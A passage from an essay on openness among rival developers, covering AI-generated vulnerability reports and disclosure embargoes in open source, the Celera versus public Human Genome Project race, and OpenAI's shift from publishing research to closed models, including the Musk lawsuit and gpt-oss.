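Other projects have the same trouble. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the OpenSSL team says that messages to its security address had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Not all of the reports are good. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes the decision to a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant submissions.

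AI has thus supplied the many searchers that Hibbard hoped for, but there are now too few people to repair the flaws. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites figures from Anthropic, whose model had scanned more than a thousand projects. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had so far repaired 97 of the flaws. The final proportion should be higher, since some of the reports were presumably too recent for a repair. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves and reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

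AI also makes a secret less likely to last, because people who run similar tools on the same code find the same flaws. In *Documentation*, an exchange among kernel developers in May, Tarreau (2026) said the kernel's security team had received about one duplicate report a day over the previous week. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of fault, and it found a recently published flaw without any hint.

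Hypothetical numbers illustrate the effect. If outsiders have a probability d of finding a given flaw each day, the chance that it stays undiscovered for T days is (1 − d)^T. When d is 1%, that chance is 87% for 14 days and 40% for 90 days. When d is 10%, it is 48% for 7 days, 23% for 14 days and practically zero for 90 days.

Projects have responded in different ways.

| Project | Usual limit on secrecy | Flaws found with AI |
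|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | 14 days from the first message | No separate rule |
| Linux kernel | 7 days once the release process starts, exceptionally 14 | Finders must treat them as public |
| GNOME | 30 days, down from 90 | Same rule for all flaws |
| OpenStack | 90 days | No separate rule, but its coordinator discourages unnecessary embargoes |

The kernel's developers still ask finders not to publish the steps that trigger a flaw. Tarreau thinks this slows down unskilled attackers, though serious criminals may already have been using the flaw for weeks. Joshua Peisach, another participant in the exchange, objected that an announcement draws attention to a flaw few people would otherwise have noticed. His objection is less convincing for the kernel, which many people are scanning and for which many reports are duplicates, than for an obscure program that nobody else has examined.

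GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, thought immediate publication was too harsh on maintainers, who might feel pressed to fix flaws urgently. It cut the maximum time a flaw can be kept secret to 30 days because its maintainers nearly always fixed a flaw within three weeks or not at all, so a longer embargo protected nobody. In the post announcing the change, the person who had tracked GNOME's embargoes since 2020 said he was tired of the work and would stop, and nobody else was doing it.

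Heavy workloads also cause leaks. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the large number of private reports was causing more accidental breaches, and that overworked programmers were pasting secret details into public AI services to get help with repairs. Stanley, who coordinates disclosures for OpenStack, argued that publishing immediately would let many more people help. Colleagues who preferred embargoes replied that some AI companies promise not to train their models on customers' text, and that searching for flaws still costs time and money. Stanley settled on using embargoes only where necessary.

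An embargo can also end almost immediately. In May 2026 a researcher told linux-distros about a serious kernel flaw called Dirty Frag and proposed five days of secrecy. But a repair was already public, someone else had recognised what it was for, and the details were out within four hours. Vanhoef saw the same danger in OpenBSD's unexplained repair, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that AI makes it worse by turning public clues into working attacks faster.

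Companies have started to pay for help, as they did after Heartbleed. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five new industry initiatives announced within two months in 2026. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects still lack reliable funding.

### Why a short secret can hold

People under an embargo have to keep a flaw secret for only a week or two, and nearly all of them want the fix to reach users eventually. The group is small, so whoever found the flaw has few people to question if they suspect a leak. Everyone can see when a member publishes early, and people who find future flaws can tell that member late or not at all.

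Members also need one another again soon. If the gain from breaking one embargo and the losses from missing later reports were in the same proportion as in the earlier example of Haeussler and colleagues' two scientists, a distributor would lose its whole gain by missing three reports. The linux-distros list received about 14 reports a month in 2026, so three would arrive within a week. Even if only one in ten concerned the distributor's software, it would miss three in little more than two months.

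This deterrent works less well against someone who uses the secret quietly. OpenBSD's repair had a public date, but a member who passed a flaw to a spy agency might leave no evidence linking a later attack to the list. Honest distributors have little temptation to cheat, because a week's lead on a repair wins them some praise and then ends. A hidden AI result that sped up research could become more valuable every week, so a developer that agreed to a time limit on secrecy would have to hand over a growing advantage to rivals who couldn't tell whether it had handed over everything.

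## The race between public and private sequencing of the human genome

Between 1998 and 2001, the company Celera Genomics raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, the full set of a person's DNA. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and sequencing it means working out their order. A human genome has about three billion of these letters. The public project published its results online as it went along. Celera could download them and combine them with its own data, which it sold to subscribers. Celera was therefore like a developer that keeps its improvements secret while its rival publishes.

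### What the laboratories agreed in Bermuda

Human geneticists had no tradition of openness. In the early 1990s, teams hunting for the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis often kept data from competitors even after publishing. UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* quotes the institute's director, David Haussler, as recalling that a successful investigator "held onto their own data as long as they could". The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with no systematic policy on sharing data. In 1992 its American funders gave laboratories six months to release their data, partly to let them check it and apply for patents.

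Researchers who studied a tiny nematode worm worked differently. They had shared unfinished data since the 1970s, because it helped them to find errors and to avoid doing the same work twice. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the human project's rules to this group. Two of its leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed daily release when about fifty scientists and administrators met in Bermuda in February 1996. The resulting Bermuda Principles asked large laboratories to do two things:

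- release unfinished stretches of human sequence longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably every day, on their own websites;
- submit finished sequence, with notes on its contents, to the public databases immediately.

The participants also opposed patents on raw sequence of unknown function. In 1997 they raised the threshold for daily release to 2,000 letters and defined finished sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

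Several prominent scientists objected to daily release. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the 1996 meeting. He said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who later led Celera, and his colleague Mark Adams argued that nobody should have to release data that neither the laboratory nor outside reviewers had thoroughly checked. Sulston answered that unfinished data was only a preview, which users could ignore.

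### Why they accepted daily release

Laboratories still had 99% of the human genome to sequence, and each announced which regions it planned to sequence to avoid duplicating the others' work. From 1997, a laboratory could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. One that hid its output would have lost its claim to new regions, so even a selfish director had a reason to publish.

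Daily release also reassured smaller laboratories, which might otherwise have suspected the big centres of studying the most interesting genes before anyone else could see them. And it hindered companies that were trying to patent fragments of genes without knowing what the genes did, because a sequence was no longer new enough to patent once it was on a public website.

The large American drug maker Merck had already paid for openness because it worried that it would need permission from many patent holders before it could work on a disease. In 1994 it announced a project to put the sequences of gene fragments in a public database within 48 hours of sequencing, and by August 1995 Waterston's laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences for it. Merck expected to earn money from drugs, a complementary asset, so free gene sequences were good for its business.

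The laboratories lost less by sharing than a gene hunter would have. Each stretch of raw sequence was worth roughly as much as the next, which favours immediate sharing in the models of publishing in a race. The laboratories also earned grants for producing sequence, regardless of who analysed it. They still wanted credit for scientific papers, and between 1998 and 2003 the project repeatedly revised its rules so that data users would treat the producers fairly.

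### How the funders enforced the agreement

The delegates in Bermuda had little authority to bind anyone, but their funders did. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, provided 90% of the money for the project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH could not ban patents outright, because the US Bayh-Dole Act gave universities the first right to patent inventions made with public money. It could only discourage patents on raw sequence and watch for applications, but its grantees seem to have complied.

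The German research ministry's policy conflicted with daily release. It let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of eight companies three months' privileged access before the data became public. German companies reasonably objected that daily release could prevent patents even on real discoveries about a published gene. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but many other countries allowed no such delay.

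In March 1997 Francis Collins of the NIH and Aristides Patrinos of the US Department of Energy, another funder, wrote to the ministry that with these restrictions Germany was not, in effect, taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing laboratories, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. The ministry exempted his laboratories by early 1998. Japanese laboratories came under similar pressure that year and eventually got an exemption too, but only through an unwritten understanding.

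Compliance was uneven even where the rules were clear. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months because of technical problems. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few NIH grantees managed to publish daily, and that the important thing was rapid release before journal publication. A delay of a few weeks did little harm because the data nearly always came out.

### What Celera sold

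Venter founded Celera in May 1998 and planned to sequence the human genome within three years, while the public project was aiming for 2005. He said Celera would release data every three months, and its public rivals complained that this went against the Bermuda Principles. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes his reply that a company did not have to release anything, and that quarterly release was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

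Weitzman's *The Celera paper* describes how Celera's 300 sequencing machines together produced 175,000 short readings a day for nine months. Celera hoped to recover its costs by selling access to its database, charging for commercial use of its data, and developing and patenting its own discoveries. Most of its applications for gene patents failed.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, sets out the terms that applied from 2001, when Celera published its draft of the genome.

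| User | What the user could do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | View the draft online or order it on a DVD, without redistributing it or using it commercially | Free |
| Academic researcher | Use it in non-commercial research and publish the results | Free |
| University or non-profit institute | Have its laboratories use the subscription database | $7,500 to $15,000 a year per laboratory |
| Drug company | Use the subscription database | $5 million to $15 million a year |
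| Anyone with a commercial product | Sell the product after negotiating a licence with Celera | Private terms |

Celera's subscription terms were contracts, so it didn't need patents to enforce them. The ban on redistribution was essential, because otherwise one subscriber could have given the data to everyone. The public project put its sequence in the public domain, as Ada could have done with her grain program, so Celera was free to include it in a product that its subscribers could not pass on. A condition like copyleft might have prevented this, if the project could have enforced one on facts about nature.

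Celera's customers knew that the public project would soon publish the same genes. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and another drug company subscribed anyway because they "didn't want to wait for it". Celera was selling a head start of about two years.

### How the public project responded

Celera threatened the public project's reason for existing, since governments might stop paying for a sequence that a company promised to finish sooner. The project's leaders asked for more money and moved the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. They had wanted to produce a nearly perfect sequence, but now decided to publish a rough draft first so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. Large-scale sequencing began in mid-1999.

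The public side almost split in 1998, when Patrinos and others at the Department of Energy considered a joint venture with Celera. Some of them felt that their agency had received too little credit for starting the project. The plan collapsed when the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out about it.

The two teams announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000. Celera had put together its first version of the genome, and the public project had completed a rough draft. According to Celera's scientists, the joint announcement followed long discussions about how to reduce the hostility between the two teams. In February 2001 they published separate papers in the same week, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*.

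Competition therefore made the public project faster and, at first, less careful. Bostrom worries that developers in a close race will neglect safety to keep up. In the genome race this haste did little harm, because scientists could use a draft with gaps while the laboratories spent two more years correcting it, but the developers of a dangerous AI might not be able to correct their mistakes afterwards.

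### How far Celera depended on public data

Sequencing machines can read only a few hundred letters at a time, so researchers break DNA into fragments, read them, and have a computer join those that overlap. The public project first divided the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters whose positions it knew, then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once. This avoided having to map the pieces first, but a genome contains many near-identical passages, so the computer can easily join fragments that belong in different places.

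Random fragments leave gaps, so each part of the genome has to be read several times. Venter had once based his forecast for this method on reading everything ten times. Celera's own readings covered the genome 5.1 times on average. It added the public data, cut into segments of 550 letters, which covered the genome another 2.9 times. Venter, Adams and colleagues (2001) stated openly in *The sequence of the human genome* that they had combined the two sources. On a simple count, the public project supplied more than a third of the total.

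Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that this count understated Celera's dependence. They pointed out that Celera had cut the public sequence into segments that each overlapped the next by exactly half, so there were no gaps and a computer could easily put the segments back in order. They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. When they cut it up as Celera had done, a program rebuilt it with half the sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With the same quantity of randomly placed segments, the figure was less than 2,000.

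Waterston and colleagues also noted that Celera had used public maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes. Celera had made two versions of the genome. For the second, which it used for all the biological analysis in its paper, it sorted its own readings into groups defined by the public project's mapped pieces. It had published no version made from its own data alone. Waterston and colleagues concluded that Celera had neither produced an independent sequence nor properly tested its method, though they accepted that the method might work.

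Celera's scientists replied that the test was unrealistic. Myers, Sutton and colleagues wrote in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002) that they had started with 677,708 separate pieces of public sequence, not with the public project's assembled genome. Most of these pieces were rough and contained errors, whereas chromosome 22 was finished and made up only 1% of the genome. They repeated the test with Celera's own program. When they used chromosome 22 alone and did not allow for errors, half the sequence lay in stretches of at least 2.5 million letters. When they allowed for errors and included the rest of the genome, the figure for that chromosome fell to about 20,000 letters.

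They said that Celera's own data had put the pieces in order. Celera had read both ends of DNA fragments of known length, so it knew roughly how far apart the two readings from each fragment should be. Half of its sequence lay in ordered groups more than 3.56 million letters long, compared with less than 0.27 million for the public draft.

Myers and colleagues make the stronger argument about reassembly, because they ran the test on data like those Celera had used. But this doesn't make the 2001 sequence independent, and they conceded that neither version was a completely pure application of their method. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (Istrail and colleagues, 2004) gives better evidence that the method worked, because it describes another version made only from Celera's readings and short sequences from the ends of mapped pieces of DNA.

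Celera had the same incentives whoever was right. Its scientists agreed that they had used the public data to improve their product, and said they had credited the public project. Celera had both sets of data, but the public project could not add Celera's to a free database. The public project kept publishing even though a competitor was free-riding on it much as Hibbard's critics feared.

### What restrictions cost other researchers

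Celera stopped sequencing the human genome in 2001. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft, so nobody needed Celera's permission to use them. In 2005 Celera announced that it would end its database subscriptions and give its sequence data to GenBank, the American public database.

The economist Heidi Williams used this interval to measure how Celera's restrictions affected research and diagnostic testing. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. She compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. For each gene, she counted scientific papers on its links to diseases and other traits, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

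By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. If the Celera genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rates as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

Some of this difference arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes early, so Celera's genes were on average less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She also found that research on the same gene increased when Celera's restrictions ended. She then compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it was in, but scientists knew less about the second group for years afterwards.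 From these tests together, she estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

Academic research suffered even though academics could use Celera's data for free. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to reveal their ideas to Celera to negotiate a licence, and Celera might copy them because it was developing its own products.

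The estimate may overstate the total loss, because researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. The list of diagnostic tests was voluntary and incomplete. Williams did not try to decide whether Celera did more harm than good overall. If Celera's entry led to the whole genome being sequenced two years sooner, everyone benefited, including people who never used its data.

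### Why the public project stayed open

The public laboratories did not need customers. Governments and a charity funded them, so they lost no income when a drug company subscribed to Celera's database. The risk was that these funders would stop paying, which would have left the laboratories' commitment to openness of little use. Instead, the funders paid for a faster project. But companies develop most of the leading AI models, and they have to satisfy customers or investors. Governments could fund open AI laboratories as they funded sequencing, but no two funders now pay for close to 90% of the work.

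Funders could also check whether a laboratory was keeping its promise, because they knew which region it had claimed and could count the letters of sequence it had posted online. An AI laboratory's most valuable result may be a training method, and a funder can't easily tell whether a laboratory is withholding one. Grant conditions applied only to laboratories that took the grants, so nobody could make Celera follow the Bermuda Principles. The same would be true of an AI company that funded its own work.

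The most important difference is that the winner of a race to strong AI might be able to keep its lead. Celera could restrict its own copy of the sequence, but every person carries a genome, and anyone with enough machines could sequence one. Its lead therefore lasted only until the public project reached the same genes. Owning the sequence did not make Celera's machines faster or stop its rivals from sequencing. A developer with a strong AI might use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead, or even, as Hibbard feared, to prevent others from building one. If rivals could reproduce the system within two years whatever the owner did, the incentives would be closer to those in genomics, and the owner would be in a similar position to Celera, selling early access to what would soon be free.

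## OpenAI's move from a promise of openness to closed models

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that intended to publish its work. By March 2023 it was selling access to its best model, GPT-4, and would not say how large the model was. OpenAI has attributed the change to safety concerns and the cost of research, while critics say it was protecting a commercial lead. Elon Musk, one of its founders, later sued it, and emails and notes released during the dispute show what the founders intended.

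### What the founders said in public and in private

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would share any patents with the world and that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". This encouragement was much weaker than the Bermuda Principles, because it set no deadline and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. The certificate of incorporation was also vague. It said the organisation would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which left the directors to decide when that was.

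It isn't clear whether the founding statement made an exception for safety. On its website, OpenAI now says that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release with the words "as is possible safely", and ITPro's *Elon Musk co-founds OpenAI non-profit research firm* quoted the same version. But Technology Decisions' *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation* printed the sentence without "safely", so both wordings may have circulated at the launch.

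Musk presented openness as a safety measure. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI, so that no small group alone could have its power. Hibbard had made much the same argument.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, privately told Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was writing about an article that criticised open AI and considered a sudden, explosive improvement in the technology. If a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished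 technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after he sued.

The main text of OpenAI's post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, which VentureBeat quotes. There he says that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom was referring to the same motive when he wrote that talented researchers want to publish. OpenAI was also far behind Google at the time, and in the models of sharing during a race, a follower has the most to gain by publishing.

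The email is good evidence that safety mattered to the founders, because OpenAI did not yet have a product, shareholders or a lead to protect. But it also shows that the public promise was provisional almost from the start. Bostrom had objected that rivals would not trust openness that a developer could reverse. In OpenAI's case, outsiders did not know that the founders already planned to reverse it.

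OpenAI hinted that it would become less open in April 2018, when it published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow on the way to AGI. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead.

### What OpenAI withheld from GPT-2 to GPT-4

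The GPT models are language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next.

| Model | What outsiders received | What OpenAI withheld | Reason it gave | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a small version, then larger versions in stages | The full weights, for nine months; the training code and data | People might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text | Publicity, and time to study misuse |
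| GPT-3, 2020 | A detailed paper and paid access | The weights | Income for research, the cost of running the model, control of misuse | Customers, and a licensing deal with Microsoft |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results, a discussion of risks and paid access | The weights, size, hardware, data and training method | Competition and safety | More time before rivals caught up |

OpenAI at first withheld the full weights of GPT-2, but its paper explained enough of the method for two young researchers from Brown University to train their own version, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They released it in August 2019. OpenAI released the full weights in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about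 GPT-2 "misplaced" but says it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems in steps and learning from each.

OpenAI's worry about safety could have been sincere even if it was misplaced. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, and a lead that two outsiders could close in six months was not worth much, so safety or publicity explains the decision to withhold the weights better than income does. We can't tell from the timing why OpenAI finally released them, because once a copy was public, keeping the original secret no longer protected either the public or OpenAI's lead.

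OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface: a customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers and got back the model's answer, but never received the weights. This let OpenAI charge for every answer and cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not have done if they had downloaded copies. In September 2020, OpenAI shared the underlying technology with Microsoft under an exclusive licence. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and had paid for much of its research.

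OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, data and training method out of the GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told *The Verge* the week the report came out that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important. He said GPT-4 had been hard to build and many companies wanted to build the same thing. He considered training data a technology too, and said OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. Some critics suspected that OpenAI had another motive, because a list of sources would have helped copyright owners sue.

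Sutskever also said in that interview that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open. In a post a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it no longer believed in releasing everything and now wanted to share access and benefits safely. That statement is slightly at odds with its later defence against Musk, that the founders had agreed in 2016 to become less open. Both can be true if the early staff believed in releasing everything only for the time being, but in that case OpenAI was partly carrying out an old plan when it became less open.

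### Safety, capital and the value of a lead

OpenAI has a strong argument that it needed more money. Its founders announced commitments of a billion dollars, but OpenAI says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders calculated how much computing AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed about the scale, and wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a profit-making arm that capped investors' earnings the following March, according to its timeline of the dispute. Without the money, OpenAI would probably have had to leave the most capable models to Google, and its openness would have had little effect on how strong AI was built.

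Investors expect a return, which is usually harder for a company to provide if it gives its product away. The need for capital therefore helps explain why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind a paid interface. It cannot explain why the founders first planned to be less open, because OpenAI did not conclude that it needed more capital until a year after Sutskever's email. The need for capital is also hard to separate from the value of a lead, because investors were paying for the profits that a lead would bring.

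The safety argument for secrecy is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and published methods help careless developers catch up, as Bostrom feared. OpenAI spent about eight months testing GPT-4 and working on its safety before launching it, and gave the danger of speeding up a race as one reason. A company that cared only about income would have been tempted to launch earlier. On this view, even the model's size is relevant to safety, because knowing it could help rivals build similar models sooner. But the same reasoning would justify hiding anything that preserves a lead, so a company that followed it would behave in nearly the same way as one pursuing its commercial interests.

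Critics can answer that OpenAI itself did much to speed up the race. It launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4, and competitors hurried to respond. When it introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full chain of thought from users, saying this was partly to protect its competitive advantage. When it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it had still not published the model's size or training method, although people could by then download models that were about as good. Publishing these details would hardly have added to the danger. Some of them might still have helped rivals copy newer models or helped copyright owners in court, and either concern explains the silence better than fear of misuse does.

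Critics also point to OpenAI's changing descriptions of its mission. In its early tax filings, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence that mentions neither sharing nor safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of the word "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. A change of wording in a tax filing is weak evidence of how a laboratory handles its models, but it makes the laboratory harder to hold to its original statement.

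The evidence seems to fit a motive of safety in 2016, safety or publicity for GPT-2, money for GPT-3, and competition for GPT-4. We can't tell from it how much each motive contributed, or whether OpenAI would have published GPT-4's design if only one had applied. This may matter less for the stability of open development than the fact that safety, money and competition all become stronger reasons for secrecy as AI improves. A more capable model is more dangerous, usually costs more to develop, and is worth more to a developer that has it first. A promise of openness that gives way to any of these reasons is therefore least reliable when developers are close to building strong AI.

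### What Musk's lawsuit did and did not settle

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in February 2024. In his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. He originally asked the court to make OpenAI continue sharing its research and technology with the public.

By the time of the trial, the case was mostly about money and control. Mediafax's *Musk renunță la acuzațiile de fraudă în procesul cu OpenAI* reports that after Musk dropped the allegations of fraud, only two of his 26 claims went forward: that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring. None of this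 would have required OpenAI to publish a model. Non-profits and companies can both keep their work secret or publish it, so a victory for Musk would not necessarily have restored openness.

The evidence about what the founders agreed was mixed. OpenAI had Musk's "Yup" and showed that in 2017 he had wanted a for-profit company with himself as chief executive and majority owner. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers said that his donations had come without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Musk's side could point to Brockman's diary from late 2017, in which Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because that would turn out to be a lie if they formed a company three months later.

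OpenAI accused Musk of leaving out the context. It published notes of a call in which Musk and Sutskever discussed forming a company bound to the mission, and Musk said the non-profit "should still exist in some form". So the founders had discussed making a profit and withholding science, but the notes and emails do not show that they agreed on the arrangement OpenAI eventually adopted, in which most of its important models were closed and Microsoft was a privileged partner.

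The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the charitable trust question if they found the claim too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

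Musk said he would appeal. By August he had asked for a separate final judgment that would let him do so, but had not filed a notice of appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had sent the whole dispute to a mediator. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports a jury trial set for 15 March 2027, but that trial is in a different case, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of restricting competition among chatbots, and it will not decide what the founders promised.

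The time limit makes a promise of openness hard to enforce in court. OpenAI closed gradually, so a donor who sued over GPT-2 would have been complaining about a nine-month delay, while one who waited until the change was unmistakable might, like Musk, sue too late. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, can also act. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions about safety and the non-profit's control, but they did not require it to resume publishing its research.

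### Releasing models below the best

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss under the permissive Apache licence (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). They were its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. In OpenAI's tests, the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of its smaller paid models, on reasoning problems. OpenAI also let users read the model's full reasoning, which it had hidden in o1.

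OpenAI had trained the larger model further in biology and hacking to check what a malicious user might do with the weights. It reported that even then the model did not reach the level it classes as high risk. This was a more careful version of what it had tried with GPT-2, and it supports the view that OpenAI will share a model when it thinks doing so is safe.

But the release also suited OpenAI's business. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away a strong reasoning model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not their top priority. Companies that could not send private data to OpenAI's computers might now use its models instead of Chinese ones. OpenAI gave up little, because people could already download rival reasoning models and it launched the much stronger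 GPT-5 two days after the release.

The gpt-oss models are more than publicity, since they are useful to anyone who wants to run or adapt them. With them, OpenAI returned to open weights but not to open development, because it withheld the training data and much of the method. Its best models also stayed closed. OpenAI's list of releases for autumn 2026 includes several models in its GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 series, which it sells through its own services.

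Releasing models weaker than its best can be a stable policy for a leading developer, since it gives away only models that no longer provide much of an advantage. Each explanation for secrecy predicts this policy, because an older model is also less dangerous and less profitable. How much outsiders gain depends on the delay. HashiCorp's licence at least sets a date when each version becomes free, whereas OpenAI promised no schedule for releasing the models that followed gpt-oss.

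OpenAI also supported an open letter about open weights in July 2026. A company can support open weights in general without promising to publish the weights of its own best models, so this support is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a system that gave it a decisive lead.

### The promise to assist another project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

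If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one fewer competitor in the race, and the leader could spend more time on safety. The promise doesn't require OpenAI to make anything public, since it could give all its help in private. It also doesn't cover what OpenAI should do when it is ahead.

The trigger is imprecise despite its numbers. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%, the rival would have a better-than-even chance, but OpenAI could deny that the rival was about to get there first. If OpenAI gave itself 20%, it would more clearly have to help, though it would also have less to lose. The Charter doesn't specify who makes these estimates or who decides whether a rival's values are good enough. OpenAI presumably does both, and its judgement would be under the most pressure when billions of dollars depended on the answer.

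The Charter names no penalty or outside judge, and a rival that expected help has no contract to sue on. OpenAI's board could order the company to help, but events in November 2023 showed how limited its power was. Sutskever testified in a deposition for Musk's case that after the board dismissed Altman, its members briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. The merger did not happen. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board was not applying the Charter's clause, but it would have faced the same employees and investors if it had tried.

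A cap on investors' returns once also made the promise more believable. OpenAI's 2023 post mentioned the clause together with this cap, which was meant to reduce the temptation to seize unlimited value. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, so investors now have more to lose if OpenAI stops competing.

The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman's principles from that April do not repeat it. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover the same situation, but he names no condition that would trigger the collaboration and does not promise to stop competing. He also says that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions and will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The Decoder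 reads this as explicitly reserving the right to change course. A rival deciding whether to slow down for safety could hardly rely on OpenAI's help, because OpenAI alone decides whether the promise applies and can withdraw it.

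## Meta, DeepSeek and other firms that give away model weights

OpenAI gives away only models well below its best. Meta and several Chinese companies have at times released the weights of their strongest models, after paying for the chips and staff to train them. Any competitor can download these weights and learn from them. Most of the companies hope to earn the money back from something else, and Meta and Alibaba now keep their best models closed.

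### What a company gains by releasing weights

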